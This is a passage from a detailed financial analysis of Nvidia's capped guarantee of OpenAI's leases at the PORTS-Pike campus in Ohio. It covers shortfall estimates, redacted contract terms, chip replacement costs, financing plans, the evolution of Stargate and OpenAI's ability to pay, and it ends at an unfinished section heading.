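The recovery from a sale is the price minus the costs of selling. A new lease brings in rent over many years, so the landlord and Nvidia have to convert it into a present value. The contract sets a discount rate, presumably for this purpose. At an illustrative 7% a year, 20 years of OpenAI's rent on an average building would be worth about $12.2 billion when the lease began. A replacement tenant paying two-thirds as much would therefore bring the recovery close to the $8 billion case.

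The $105 billion cap on Nvidia's total payments would matter only if losses across the campus were extreme. Suppose each of the nine buildings had the hypothetical $12 billion minimum. If OpenAI abandoned them all and $8 billion were recovered on each, Nvidia would owe $36 billion. If nothing were recovered, the shortfalls would total $108 billion. Nvidia would pay $105 billion, and SB Energy and its lenders would lose the other $3 billion. The cap is cumulative, so a $12 billion payment on one building would leave at most $93 billion for the other eight.

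Each building's guarantee also has its own limit, so the landlord of one worthless building could not draw on the unused part of another building's guarantee. If the limits add up to $105 billion, they average $11.7 billion per building.

### What the $105 billion represents

Nvidia emphasizes that it is supporting only "defined portions" of the lease and power payments, but the cap on its guarantee is close to the full present value of OpenAI's rent on the nine buildings. The rent would total about $207 billion over 20 years, nearly twice the cap, but much of it is due in the 2040s. Discounted at 7%, it is worth about $110 billion at the start of the leases.

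The guaranteed amount is also close to the cost of construction. The contract's minimum values consist of costs related to the data centers, their power and the transmission lines. Nine buildings at about $9.2 billion each would cost $83 billion, and the same share of the planned gas plants and power lines, 53%, would cost another $20 billion, for a total of $103 billion. The match may be partly luck, since the contract may count payments for electricity rather than the cost of the plants. Still, it suggests that Nvidia is guaranteeing most of the cost of building the first half of the campus, excluding chips.

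Nvidia's guarantee gives lenders strong protection once a building opens. If SB Energy borrowed 80% of the cost of an average building, the loan would be about $7.4 billion. A payment near the $11.7 billion average could repay the whole loan even if the building were worthless.

### What Nvidia redacted

Anyone outside the deal has to estimate these amounts because Nvidia removed most of the numbers from the published contract. The redactions and omissions include:

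- the formula for the shortfall and the discount rate
- the schedule of minimum values for each building
- the time Nvidia has to check a default
- the detailed terms of its options after a default
- the credit rating at which OpenAI would no longer need the guarantee
- three of the nine events that end the guarantee

US securities rules let a company withhold contract terms that are not material to investors and that it treats as confidential. Nvidia said everything it redacted met both conditions. That claim is reasonable for an email address or a notice period, but hard to accept for the formula that would determine how many billions of dollars Nvidia owed.

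The redactions also make the cap less certain than it sounds. The limit on each building has an exception in the redacted formula, and some payments for running costs do not count toward that limit. These exceptions may still fit within the contract's overall cap of $105 billion for all the guarantees. But if Nvidia took over leases instead of paying shortfalls, it would owe rent as a tenant, and its spending could exceed $105 billion.

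### Why the exposure falls

Nvidia expects the amount it guarantees on each building to shrink over the 20-year lease. SB Energy, the landlord, needs less protection as it uses OpenAI's rent to repay its construction loans. A default in year 19 would cost SB Energy only the last year or so of rent.

How quickly the minimum value falls depends on the schedule that Nvidia left out. The figures below use the hypothetical $12 billion building to compare two possible schedules. In one, the minimum value falls by the same amount each year. In the other, it follows the balance of a 20-year loan at 7% interest, which falls slowly at first because the early payments go mostly to interest.

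| Years after the lease begins | Equal yearly reductions | Following a 7% loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| 5 | $9 billion | $10.3 billion |
| 10 | $6 billion | $8 billion |
| 15 | $3 billion | $4.6 billion |
| 20 | Nothing | Nothing |

The loan pattern seems more likely, since the guarantee exists to help SB Energy borrow. If so, Nvidia would still be guaranteeing about two-thirds of the original amount halfway through the lease. Either way, Nvidia will probably never have the full $105 billion at risk at once, because its guarantees on the buildings that open in 2028 will have started to shrink before the last buildings open in 2030.

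Nvidia's loss in a default might not shrink over time, even though the maximum it could lose falls steadily, because the building may also lose value. In 2040, Nvidia would guarantee a smaller sum, but the landlord would be trying to find a new tenant for a 12-year-old data center.

### What ends the guarantee

The guarantee on a building ends after 20 years at the latest. It also ends once the landlord has received the full shortfall payment, and Nvidia then has no further obligations for that building.

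OpenAI can release Nvidia from its guarantee much earlier by earning a satisfactory credit rating. The required rating is probably investment grade, since lenders usually want that from a tenant. OpenAI could also provide a letter of credit or similar promise from a bank with a high enough rating. If another company has taken over the building, that company's rating could also release Nvidia.

The published terms don't reinstate the guarantee if OpenAI's rating later falls. Under those terms, if OpenAI reached the required grade in 2031 and failed in 2036, the landlord would have no claim on Nvidia. A redacted clause may deal with this. If none does, lenders to the campus can rely on Nvidia only until a rating agency gives OpenAI the required grade, and agencies have sometimes rated borrowers too highly.

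The guarantee also ends if OpenAI terminates a lease under its own terms, which it may be able to do if SB Energy misses certain deadlines. Lenders are therefore protected if OpenAI fails, but not if their own borrower does.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Nvidia's guarantee doesn't cover construction overruns, the eight later buildings, or the chips, which OpenAI must pay for separately. Nvidia is also not liable for changes SB Energy and OpenAI make to the lease without its written approval.

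Nvidia has the option, at its sole discretion, to support the remaining 3.75 gigawatts (rounded to 3.8 in its filings), and may do so in phases. Adding all eight buildings at the same rate would bring the total to about $198 billion. Under the contract, the total rises as Nvidia signs further guarantees, so the existing $105 billion would not have to cover the whole campus.

SB Energy cannot rely on this option, because Nvidia could refuse if OpenAI looked weak, which is when SB Energy would most need the support. But Nvidia would already be exposed to the first nine buildings, so it might support a few more if that kept OpenAI in business and prevented a much larger loss.

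### OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia

OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for any payments under the guarantees, but that debt would fall due just after OpenAI had failed to pay its rent. The State of AI, an industry website, noted in August that several outlets had presented the reimbursement agreement as a reason for calm.

The Next Web argues that a claim against an insolvent OpenAI would not be worth much. Nvidia itself warns in its list of risks that it may not recover its money "promptly or in full". For example, if Nvidia had paid $12 billion on a building and creditors like it received a hypothetical 20 cents on the dollar, it would get back $2.4 billion. Nvidia would also have to wait until the landlord had collected the full shortfall before pressing some of its claims against the tenant.

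OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia is more useful if OpenAI runs short of cash but survives, because Nvidia could pay the rent for a few months and collect the money later. The promise also protects Nvidia if OpenAI is solvent but no longer wants a building. OpenAI might otherwise be tempted to abandon an expensive lease and leave Nvidia to pay the rent, but under the promise it would still owe the money, to its main chip supplier instead of its landlord.

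The Next Web calls the structure a bridge rather than a subsidy. That description is fair if OpenAI becomes able to borrow without help. If OpenAI becomes insolvent first, its promise to repay Nvidia will do little to reduce Nvidia's loss.

### Finding another tenant

Re-letting the site protects Nvidia better, because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's survival. Nvidia says its computing capacity is "versatile, fungible and broadly adopted", so another cloud provider, business, AI lab or startup could take over the site. Many developers already write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and a new tenant could run those programs on the same equipment.

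The argument is convincing if OpenAI fails because a competitor beats it. People would still be using AI, and the competitor would need somewhere to run its models. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google reportedly approached the US government about the campus, which suggests that large companies would be interested. A site with power, permits and finished buildings could be worth more than the guaranteed minimum, in which case Nvidia would owe nothing.

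It is much weaker if OpenAI fails because demand for AI computing has fallen or customers will not pay enough for it. Other companies would then have empty data centers too, and rents would drop just as SB Energy was looking for a tenant. If the best offer were a third below OpenAI's rent, Nvidia would owe roughly $4 billion a building, or $36 billion for all nine. Nvidia warns in its quarterly report that the landlord may not find a replacement tenant or buyer on acceptable terms.

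The size of the campus would make this harder. OpenAI has leased all 17 buildings, so a collapse late in the project could also empty the eight that Nvidia doesn't guarantee. Their landlords would compete for the same tenants and, with no payment from Nvidia, might accept very low rents to get some income. Few companies could use even one 472-megawatt building.

Nvidia's exclusivity also reduces the number of possible tenants. The contract requires the buildings to use Nvidia's computing designs for at least 20 years after the lease begins, with limited exceptions. This would make Google, which designs its own AI chips, a less likely tenant. Nvidia could presumably waive the requirement to avoid a large payment, but that would allow a competitor's chips into the site, which Nvidia provided the guarantee to prevent.

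### Nvidia's earlier guarantees

Nvidia's earlier lease guarantees are for cloud companies that rent out its chips, and could cost it at most $3.5 billion. These guarantees shrink over five to seven years, compared with 20 years in Ohio. The cloud companies have put $712 million in escrow, about a fifth of the most Nvidia could lose.

The nearest equivalent in Ohio is OpenAI's security deposit, but Nvidia has not disclosed its size. A deposit in the same proportion would be about $21 billion, and OpenAI is unlikely to have agreed to set aside that much.

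Nvidia's maximum exposure under the older guarantees fell by only $1 million in six months, from $3.530 billion in January to $3.529 billion in July, probably because the partners had made few lease payments by then. It is too early to tell from these guarantees whether exposure falls with time, as Nvidia claims.

### Whether Nvidia could pay

Nvidia could afford the full $105 billion today. It reported net income of $65.3 billion for the three months to 25 October, so the cap is less than five months of profit at that rate. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter through dividends and share buybacks. Suspending those payments for a year would free enough money to cover the full cap.

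A default is most likely when Nvidia is earning much less, because AI companies that could not pay their rent would also buy fewer chips. Nvidia would still have to honor its supply commitments, which rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, though it can cancel or adjust some of them before it places firm orders. Its $30 billion investment in OpenAI could become worthless at the same time.

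Nvidia has also agreed to buy up to $36 billion of computing capacity from cloud companies if they cannot sell it to anyone else, and it has signed $20 billion of data center leases that it plans to pass on to other companies. Together with the guarantees, these come to about $165 billion. Nvidia is unlikely to lose the whole amount, but a general slump in AI would increase the cost of all these commitments at once.

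The $33.4 billion of debt on Nvidia's July balance sheet does not include the $105 billion guarantee. The State of AI reported that Nvidia disclosed the guarantee under a filing category that includes off-balance-sheet obligations. Leaving it out of the debt figure is normal for a promise that may never require a payment, but an investor who looks only at Nvidia's debt will miss it.

Investors can lose confidence in a guarantor quickly, as they did with Nvidia in November. Its shares had fallen 40% in a month by 20 November, during a wider fall in technology stocks, as Tangermann (2026) reported in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*. Some causes were specific to Nvidia, including the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. A lower share price does not reduce the cash Nvidia has available to pay a claim, and the business was still growing fast.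 Kress, now interim chief executive as well as finance chief, raised the forecast for next year's revenue growth from 70% to 75%, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*.

The accounting inquiry could matter more to lenders, because they will judge the guarantee by Nvidia's accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission's investigation is at an early stage, according to AFP's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026). It is unclear which accounting issues the regulator is examining, so there is no basis yet for connecting them to the Ohio guarantee.

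## The chips and the total cost

OpenAI's lease and Nvidia's guarantee do not cover the computers, which will cost more than everything else on the campus combined. Filling all 17 buildings once would take roughly $280 billion to $375 billion of Nvidia equipment. That is close to the about $390 billion OpenAI will owe in rent over 20 years, and OpenAI will probably have to replace the equipment several times in that period.

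### One set of chips

Nvidia expects each generation of its equipment in the first 4.25 gigawatts to include about 1.5 million GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, and to bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. That works out to about 2.8 kilowatts and $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, or $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. A GPU alone costs less, because these figures include the other processors and networking equipment that Nvidia sells with it.

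At the same rate, the full 8 gigawatts would hold about 2.8 million GPUs. OpenAI could buy them in stages. The 800 megawatts due in 2028 would need about 280,000 GPUs, costing $28 billion to $38 billion.

The $350 billion of chip financing reportedly under discussion in July is within the cost range for 8 gigawatts of chips, which suggests the talks covered chips for the whole campus. The published summaries do not confirm that all the money was for Ohio.

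The cost of equipping a gigawatt of data center capacity has risen with each generation of Nvidia's products. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress gave the company's potential revenue per gigawatt for its last three generations. The other columns apply those figures to the Ohio campus.

| Generation | Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt | First 4.25 gigawatts | All 8 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
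| Hopper | $18 billion | $77 billion | $144 billion |
| Blackwell | $25 billion | $106 billion | $200 billion |
| Vera Rubin, shipping since August | $40 billion | $170 billion | $320 billion |

Part of the increase comes from Nvidia selling more kinds of equipment, including processors and networking gear that customers might once have bought from other companies. So a customer's total bill has probably risen more slowly than Nvidia's revenue.

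OpenAI may pay more than Vera Rubin prices in Ohio. Vera Rubin systems will be about two years old when the first buildings open, so OpenAI will probably install something newer. Memory chips have also become much more expensive, and Kress said Nvidia's price increases would take effect early next year. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that by November, rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the coming fiscal year.

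### What the $500 billion could include

The Information reported in June that the campus would cost $500 billion or more, but it did not publish a breakdown. The table gives an estimated breakdown based on the amounts now available.

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First full set of Nvidia equipment | $280 billion to $375 billion | Inferred from Nvidia's figures for 4.25 gigawatts |
| Data center buildings | About $157 billion | Inferred from SB Energy's disclosed spending plan |
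| Gas plants | $33.3 billion | Disclosed by the US government |
| Transmission lines and substations | $4.2 billion | Disclosed by the US government and Nvidia |
| Total | About $475 billion to $570 billion | Inferred |
| The Information's figure | At least $500 billion | Reported |

The reported figure is therefore credible as the cost of building the campus and filling it with computing equipment once. The total could be higher, because the table leaves out the gas pipeline, interest during construction and any computing equipment from other suppliers. Nvidia also sells many of its products through server makers, which add their own costs.

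It is unclear whether The Information's sources counted the gas plants. TechRadar's *Nvidia could invest $250bn in OpenAI's 10Gw Ohio data center* describes the power supply as funded separately through the trade deal with Japan. Without the plants and power lines, the reported $350 billion of chips and the estimated $157 billion of buildings total $507 billion.

A simpler calculation gives almost the same answer. *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center* (Burke, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had put the cost of a complete AI data center at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. Ten gigawatts at that rate would cost $500 billion to $600 billion.

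Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, estimated how much Nvidia was guaranteeing by subtracting Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt from Huang's range for the cost per gigawatt. That left $10 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt for land, power and shell, or $42 billion to $85 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia actually capped its guarantee at $105 billion, about $25 billion per gigawatt. Burke's estimate may be too low because Nvidia's revenue figure is per gigawatt of IT load, while Huang may have been counting a data center's total power. If he was, each gigawatt of IT load would cost $63 billion to $75 billion, leaving more for the buildings and power supply.

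Comparisons with other campuses also depend on the measure used. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, and that the developers had raised $15 billion for the site. The table compares the two campuses by total power and leaves out Ohio's gas plants and transmission lines.

| Cost per gigawatt of total power | Abilene | PORTS-Pike |
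|---|---|---|
| Chips | $33 billion | $28 billion to $38 billion |
| Buildings | $12.5 billion | $16 billion |
| Both | $46 billion | $44 billion to $53 billion |

PORTS-Pike looks expensive mainly because it is so large. Its buildings would cost about a quarter more per gigawatt than those in Abilene, but SB Energy's cost figure is a forecast for buildings that will open years later.

### How often the chips would need replacing

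Nvidia says the Ohio site can support "multiple upgrade cycles" over 20 years but doesn't say how many. Burke expects the site to outlast at least five generations of chips. The total cost depends heavily on how long OpenAI keeps each set of chips.

| OpenAI replaces the chips every | Sets bought over 20 years | Total at today's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2 | $560 billion to $750 billion |
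| 7 years | 3 | $840 billion to $1.1 trillion |
| 5 years | 4 | $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion |
| 4 years | 5 | $1.4 trillion to $1.9 trillion |

The main reason to replace chips early is the campus's limited power supply. An old chip uses electricity and space that a newer one could use to do more work. Kress said Vera Rubin delivers 30 times as much output per megawatt as Grace Blackwell Ultra, a version of the previous generation. Even if OpenAI got only a tenth of that improvement, new chips would triple a building's output for the same rent.

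In a blog post about financing, Nvidia points out that customers still use its A100 chip, introduced in 2020, and says the chip's economic life could approach a decade. The hourly price of renting an H100, a Hopper-generation chip, on a one-year contract rose from about $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

Those prices are good evidence that old chips are valuable during a shortage, but weaker evidence of what old chips will be worth in the 2030s. Nvidia expects demand to exceed supply at least until January 2028, just before the first Ohio buildings open. Rents for older chips could fall once newer ones are easier to buy.

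OpenAI could reduce the cost of upgrading by selling its old chips, but a buyer would need somewhere to run them. Running all the chips from the Ohio campus would require another 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, and sites with that much power are scarce.

It seems most reasonable to assume that the chips would be replaced every five to seven years, since big cloud companies generally spread the cost of servers over five or six. If each set lasted six years, the chips would cost $47 billion to $63 billion a year, roughly two and a half to three times the rent.

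### Paying for the chips

On 10 August, two weeks after news of the July talks, Nvidia (2026) announced a broader plan that would rely mainly on other companies' money. It had signed memorandums of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. The plan may have replaced the July talks, but neither company has confirmed this.

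Under the plan, each financial firm would set up a pool of money for Nvidia's customers. Fortune (2026) reported that most of it would come from outside investors, which would limit Nvidia's risk and keep the financing off its balance sheet. The chips would serve as collateral for new debt, according to Gillespie (2026). Rigsby's *Nvidia and Wall Street Launch a $500 Billion AI Infrastructure Financing Push* explains that borrowers would have to use designs specified by Nvidia so that lenders could hand the equipment to another operator after a default.

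Nvidia might still take some of the risk. It says it may support the resale value of the equipment for up to 25% of a project, and that it will decide case by case. If it did so for all the chips in the first 4.25 gigawatts, its support could reach $38 billion to $50 billion, on top of the $105 billion guarantee on the buildings.

The financial firms aim to raise the $500 billion for many borrowers over an unspecified period, and Nvidia says it is not a single fund or a commitment to one customer. If OpenAI borrowed $350 billion for Ohio, it would use 70% of the total, so it will probably need other sources of money unless the firms raise much more than they plan.

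The memorandums were preliminary agreements that left interest rates, borrowers and timelines open. On 26 August, nine days after the Ohio signing, Nvidia (2026) still described the plan as "subject to definitive agreements". No one appears to have announced a signed contract to finance the Ohio chips since then.

It is also unclear who will own the chips. In June, Dey reported that OpenAI would control the equipment, and Nvidia has since said that OpenAI will operate it. OpenAI could control and operate the chips without owning them, by renting them from a company that investors set up for the purpose. It might instead buy them with borrowed money, giving the lenders a claim on them. OpenAI is renting the buildings and may rent the computers too, although TechRadar describes the Ohio deal as a step toward OpenAI owning its infrastructure.

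Who owns the chips would matter most if OpenAI defaulted. SB Energy would need a new tenant for the buildings, and the chips' owners or lenders would need a new user, probably the same company. A building full of working computers would be easier to let than an empty one, but only if SB Energy and the chips' owners or lenders could agree on terms. If the owners moved the chips elsewhere, SB Energy would have to find a tenant able to buy new ones, and Nvidia might have to pay more under its guarantee.

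Lenders financing the chips will also want to be repaid sooner than SB Energy's lenders, because chips lose value faster than buildings. If OpenAI borrowed $32 billion, about the price of Vera Rubin systems for the first 800 megawatts, and repaid it over five years at 8% interest, it would pay about $8 billion a year, four times the rent on the same space.

### What exclusivity means for OpenAI

Nvidia has not explained the "limited exceptions" to its 20-year exclusive right to supply the campus. The exceptions could be as minor as storage or test systems, but they would matter much more if they covered the AI chips that OpenAI is designing with Broadcom.

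Nvidia's exclusive right to supply chips for the second half of the campus may depend on its agreeing to back those buildings, although Burke describes the agreement as a guarantee that all 8 gigawatts will run on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia counts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments as about 12 gigawatts, and says this could rise to about 16 if it extends its support to the remaining 3.75 gigawatts in Ohio. If OpenAI were required to use Nvidia's chips for that capacity regardless, the 12 gigawatts should already include it.

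Exclusivity weakens OpenAI's bargaining position for the buildings it covers. If a competitor offered a better chip in 2034, OpenAI could not install it there and would still owe rent. It could still press Nvidia by delaying an upgrade or threatening to buy more of the competitor's chips for other sites, where it has deals with AMD and Broadcom. But 20 years is a very long commitment for this industry, given that Nvidia announced CUDA only in November 2006.

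OpenAI accepted these limits in return for Nvidia's guarantee. Burke argues that no other chipmaker has offered credit support for land and power on this scale, and that AMD and Broadcom will struggle to match it. Outside investors can provide some of that support instead. Apollo and Blackstone, the backers of Anthropic's expansion with Broadcom chips, are also two of the firms in Nvidia's plan.

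Nvidia has a clear financial reason to want the exclusive right. It expects a gross margin of 72% to 73% next year. At that margin, one generation of equipment in the first nine buildings would bring in $108 billion to $146 billion of gross profit, more than Nvidia's maximum payment under the guarantee. But OpenAI might have bought many of the same chips without the guarantee, or Nvidia might have sold them to someone else. The deal is worth much less to Nvidia if chips are still scarce when the buildings open, because it could then sell everything it makes without guaranteeing anyone's lease.

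## How the campus fits OpenAI's computing plans, and whether OpenAI can pay

The Ohio campus would roughly match the original Stargate plan in size and cost. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle promised 10 gigawatts of computing capacity for $500 billion in January 2025, and The Information reported nearly the same figures for Ohio 17 months later. In between, OpenAI failed to get the loans it needed to own data centers and turned to renting them. On its present revenue, OpenAI could afford the first Ohio buildings but not the finished campus.

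### From Stargate to a lease

The Stargate partners planned to build 20 data centers in four years through a new company, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*. SoftBank would arrange the financing, Oracle would provide the hardware and software infrastructure, and OpenAI would use the computing power. But by September 2025, OpenAI executives said Stargate covered almost everything OpenAI did with chips and data centers, including projects launched months before the White House announcement, Cyprus Mail (2025) reported.

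OpenAI had wanted to own its sites to depend less on cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Lenders refused to finance construction for a company that had yet to make a profit, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*. Lenders offered much better terms when Oracle signed the lease, Tom's Hardware reported. So OpenAI became Oracle's customer, and the two companies agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts at several US sites and share any cost overruns or savings.

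OpenAI had hoped to make a campus in Milam County, Texas, the first data center it built itself, but SoftBank wanted to develop and own it outright. They compromised, with SoftBank keeping ownership through SB Energy and OpenAI signing a lease in January 2026.

The Ohio deal repeats that arrangement on a much larger scale, relying on Nvidia's credit where other deals rely on Oracle's. OpenAI controls the equipment and avoids paying a cloud company's profit margin, but it has to find the money for the chips, which Oracle buys at the sites it runs.

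### What became of Nvidia's $100 billion

Nvidia's September 2025 agreement with OpenAI was a nonbinding letter of intent. Nvidia was to pay $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. By early 2026 that plan had shrunk to a $30 billion purchase of shares, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). OpenAI announced the $30 billion on 27 February in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), along with $30 billion from SoftBank and $50 billion from Amazon.

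The cash Nvidia promised OpenAI fell by 70%, but the chip plans grew. Nvidia now counts about 12 gigawatts of existing and planned OpenAI commitments, 2 gigawatts more than in the letter. In August it also added the Ohio guarantee.

### Reports that OpenAI abandoned Stargate

The Information reported early this year that the Stargate venture was largely dormant. According to Chen's summary of that report, *Stargate delays push OpenAI to seek cloud compute alternatives*, the venture had no dedicated team and no facilities under development, and the partners disagreed about leadership, structure and who would be financially responsible. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given up on the joint venture.

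Other outlets made the second report sound broader than it was. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers* describes a company that now prefers to lease. Newsquawk's *OpenAI’s USD 500bln "Stargate" plan to secure computing power is being reworked*, a short summary for traders, is closer to the original. It cites people familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI had dropped the joint venture "in favour of a series of large bilateral deals". It also includes OpenAI executives' reply that their guiding principle was still to build more computing capacity. EMSNow quotes the Financial Times as saying OpenAI had abandoned the venture "in practice", which suggests nobody had formally dissolved it.

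The reporting therefore supports only the claim that the three partners stopped using a shared company to build data centers, not that construction stopped. OpenAI had trained its GPT-5.5 model at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), so Chen's claim about facilities can be true only of the joint venture. OpenAI didn't really contest the change, writing in the same April statement that "financing models and partnership structures may evolve" as long as capacity arrived on time.

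OpenAI has not ruled out owning sites later. In November it promised to cover the electricity costs of future US campuses that it "owns and operates", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026).

OpenAI canceled or postponed some projects this spring. The Information (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had declined to expand its use of the Abilene site. In April it paused its UK project "as it reins in ambitious spending plans" before a share offering, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). It also pulled back from a 230-megawatt site in Narvik, Norway, which Microsoft took over, according to w.media's *After UK exit, Stargate pulls out of Norway data center deal* (2026). The Norwegian site would have been half the size of one average Ohio building, so these changes saved little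 compared with what OpenAI took on in August.

### OpenAI's sites and contracts

OpenAI said in April that it had already passed Stargate's goal of securing 10 gigawatts of capacity by 2029, having added more than 3 gigawatts in 90 days. Secured capacity includes contracts for data centers that haven't been built.

The table lists OpenAI's main US sites and computing contracts. Most of the dollar figures come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of signed contracts by the newsletter AIStockWire. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports the newest contract, with the cloud company TensorWave.

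| Site or contract | Partner | Size | Who owns the buildings | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1.2 gigawatts | Crusoe, the builder, and its investors | Running |
| Other Oracle sites, including Port Washington, Wisconsin | Oracle | 4.5 gigawatts | Mostly outside developers, such as Vantage | In development |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | 1.2 gigawatts (0.75 IT gigawatts) | SB Energy | Under construction |
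| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | SB Energy, with Nvidia | At least 10 gigawatts of generation (8 IT gigawatts) | SB Energy | First 0.8 gigawatts planned for 2028, the rest by 2032 |
| Azure cloud | Microsoft | $250 billion | Mostly Microsoft | In use; the contract covers future years too |
| Amazon cloud | Amazon | About $138 billion | Mostly Amazon | Signed |
| Other cloud contracts | CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion | The suppliers or their landlords | Signed; OpenAI can cancel part |
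| AMD-based capacity | TensorWave | 0.46 gigawatts for six years | TensorWave or its landlords | Announced in November |

The $138 billion figure for Amazon is an inference. It is what remains of the $730.4 billion in OpenAI contracts that AIStockWire counts after subtracting those with Oracle (about $300 billion), Microsoft, CoreWeave and Cerebras.

The gigawatts in the table are only roughly comparable. OpenAI announced a 1.2-gigawatt lease in Milam County, but SB Energy counts 753 megawatts of computing load there, or 63% of the announced figure. The equivalent share in Ohio is about 80%. The table leaves out OpenAI's announced deals for 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and 10 gigawatts of chips designed with Broadcom, because those chips need sites to run in and including them would count some capacity twice.

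Oracle's part of the plan looks more secure than it did earlier this year. A Russian news report, ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026), says the company announced in November that it had all the financing it needed for its current construction for OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the Abilene site gets most of its electricity from the regional grid and that Oracle has described the site's 350-megawatt gas plant as a backup. The gas plants for the Ohio campus would be more than 25 times as large, which is one reason the campus is riskier to build.

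The Ohio campus is by far the largest site in the table and the last to open. Its computing load would be more than ten times that of Milam County, and most of it would come online after 2029, the year OpenAI originally set for completing all of Stargate.

The campus also makes up much of Nvidia's count. The 12 gigawatts apparently include the first 4.25 in Ohio, so OpenAI has commitments for about 7.75 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment elsewhere. If Nvidia backs the rest of the campus and the count rises to about 16 gigawatts, Ohio's share would rise from 35% to half.

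Nvidia values these commitments at roughly $600 billion through 2030. That is $37.5 billion per gigawatt if they total 16 gigawatts, which is within the range Nvidia gives for Ohio, but $50 billion per gigawatt if they total 12. Nvidia is therefore probably assuming that it will extend the guarantee. It may also be assuming a faster schedule than OpenAI's, since OpenAI doesn't expect the last Ohio buildings until 2032.

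### What the capacity is for

OpenAI wants the campus both to train its models and to run its products. Training a large model takes a great many chips that constantly exchange data, so it helps to have them at one site, whereas a company can answer users' requests from many smaller data centers. The same Nvidia equipment can do both jobs, so OpenAI could move chips between them as its needs changed.

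The lease is still a bet on future demand, since OpenAI signed in 2026 for buildings that open between 2028 and 2032. It had to commit early because nobody would build the gas plants and a 50-mile power line without a tenant. If OpenAI had waited until 2030 to see how much capacity it needed, a new site might not have opened until the mid-2030s.

OpenAI's recent forecasts show how hard it is to look that far ahead. It once planned to spend $1.4 trillion on computing by 2033. In February it gave investors a target of about $600 billion through 2030. By July the figure was about $856 billion, according to a presentation obtained by the Financial Times and described in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Stan cautions that the July figure covers infrastructure as well as computing, so part of the 43% increase may come from a change in what OpenAI counted.

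Revenue has been just as unpredictable, growing 18% in the second quarter and almost 50% in the third. A few quarters at either pace would determine whether there is a shortage or a surplus of computers in 2030.

If new chips and models do the same work with much less electricity, OpenAI might need fewer gigawatts than it expects. But cheaper AI also attracts more use, and so far the growth in use has outweighed the efficiency gains. The lease lets OpenAI decide later how many chips to buy. OpenAI has much less freedom over the buildings, because its known rights to leave the lease depend on SB Energy missing deadlines.

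### The Ohio bill beside OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI's quarterly revenue reached $10 billion for the first time in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that revenue was running at about $50 billion a year by the end of September. The next table compares that rate with the annual cost of the Ohio campus, using the rent implied by SB Energy's backlog, electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and chips bought at Nvidia's prices and replaced every six years.

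| Annual cost | First 800 megawatts | Finished campus |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $2 billion | $19.5 billion |
| Electricity | $0.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Chips | $4.7 billion to $6.3 billion | $47 billion to $63 billion |
| Total | $7 billion to $9 billion | $71 billion to $87 billion |
| Share of $50 billion in revenue | 14% to 17% | 141% to 173% |

If OpenAI borrowed to buy the chips, interest would add to their cost. Even so, the first phase would be a large but ordinary expense for a company of OpenAI's present size. Rent on the finished campus, however, would take 39% of OpenAI's current revenue, and the chips would cost more than the remaining 61%.

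OpenAI already spends far more than it earns, about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter. Its adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some costs, rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. OpenAI is not yet paying rent on the Ohio campus.

*OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion. The widely quoted net loss of $38.5 billion is a poor guide to its cash needs, because most of it came from a one-time accounting charge linked to OpenAI's conversion into a conventional company. Excluding that charge and other non-cash items, the loss was about $8 billion, according to *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍* (赵), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting.

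### How much revenue OpenAI would need

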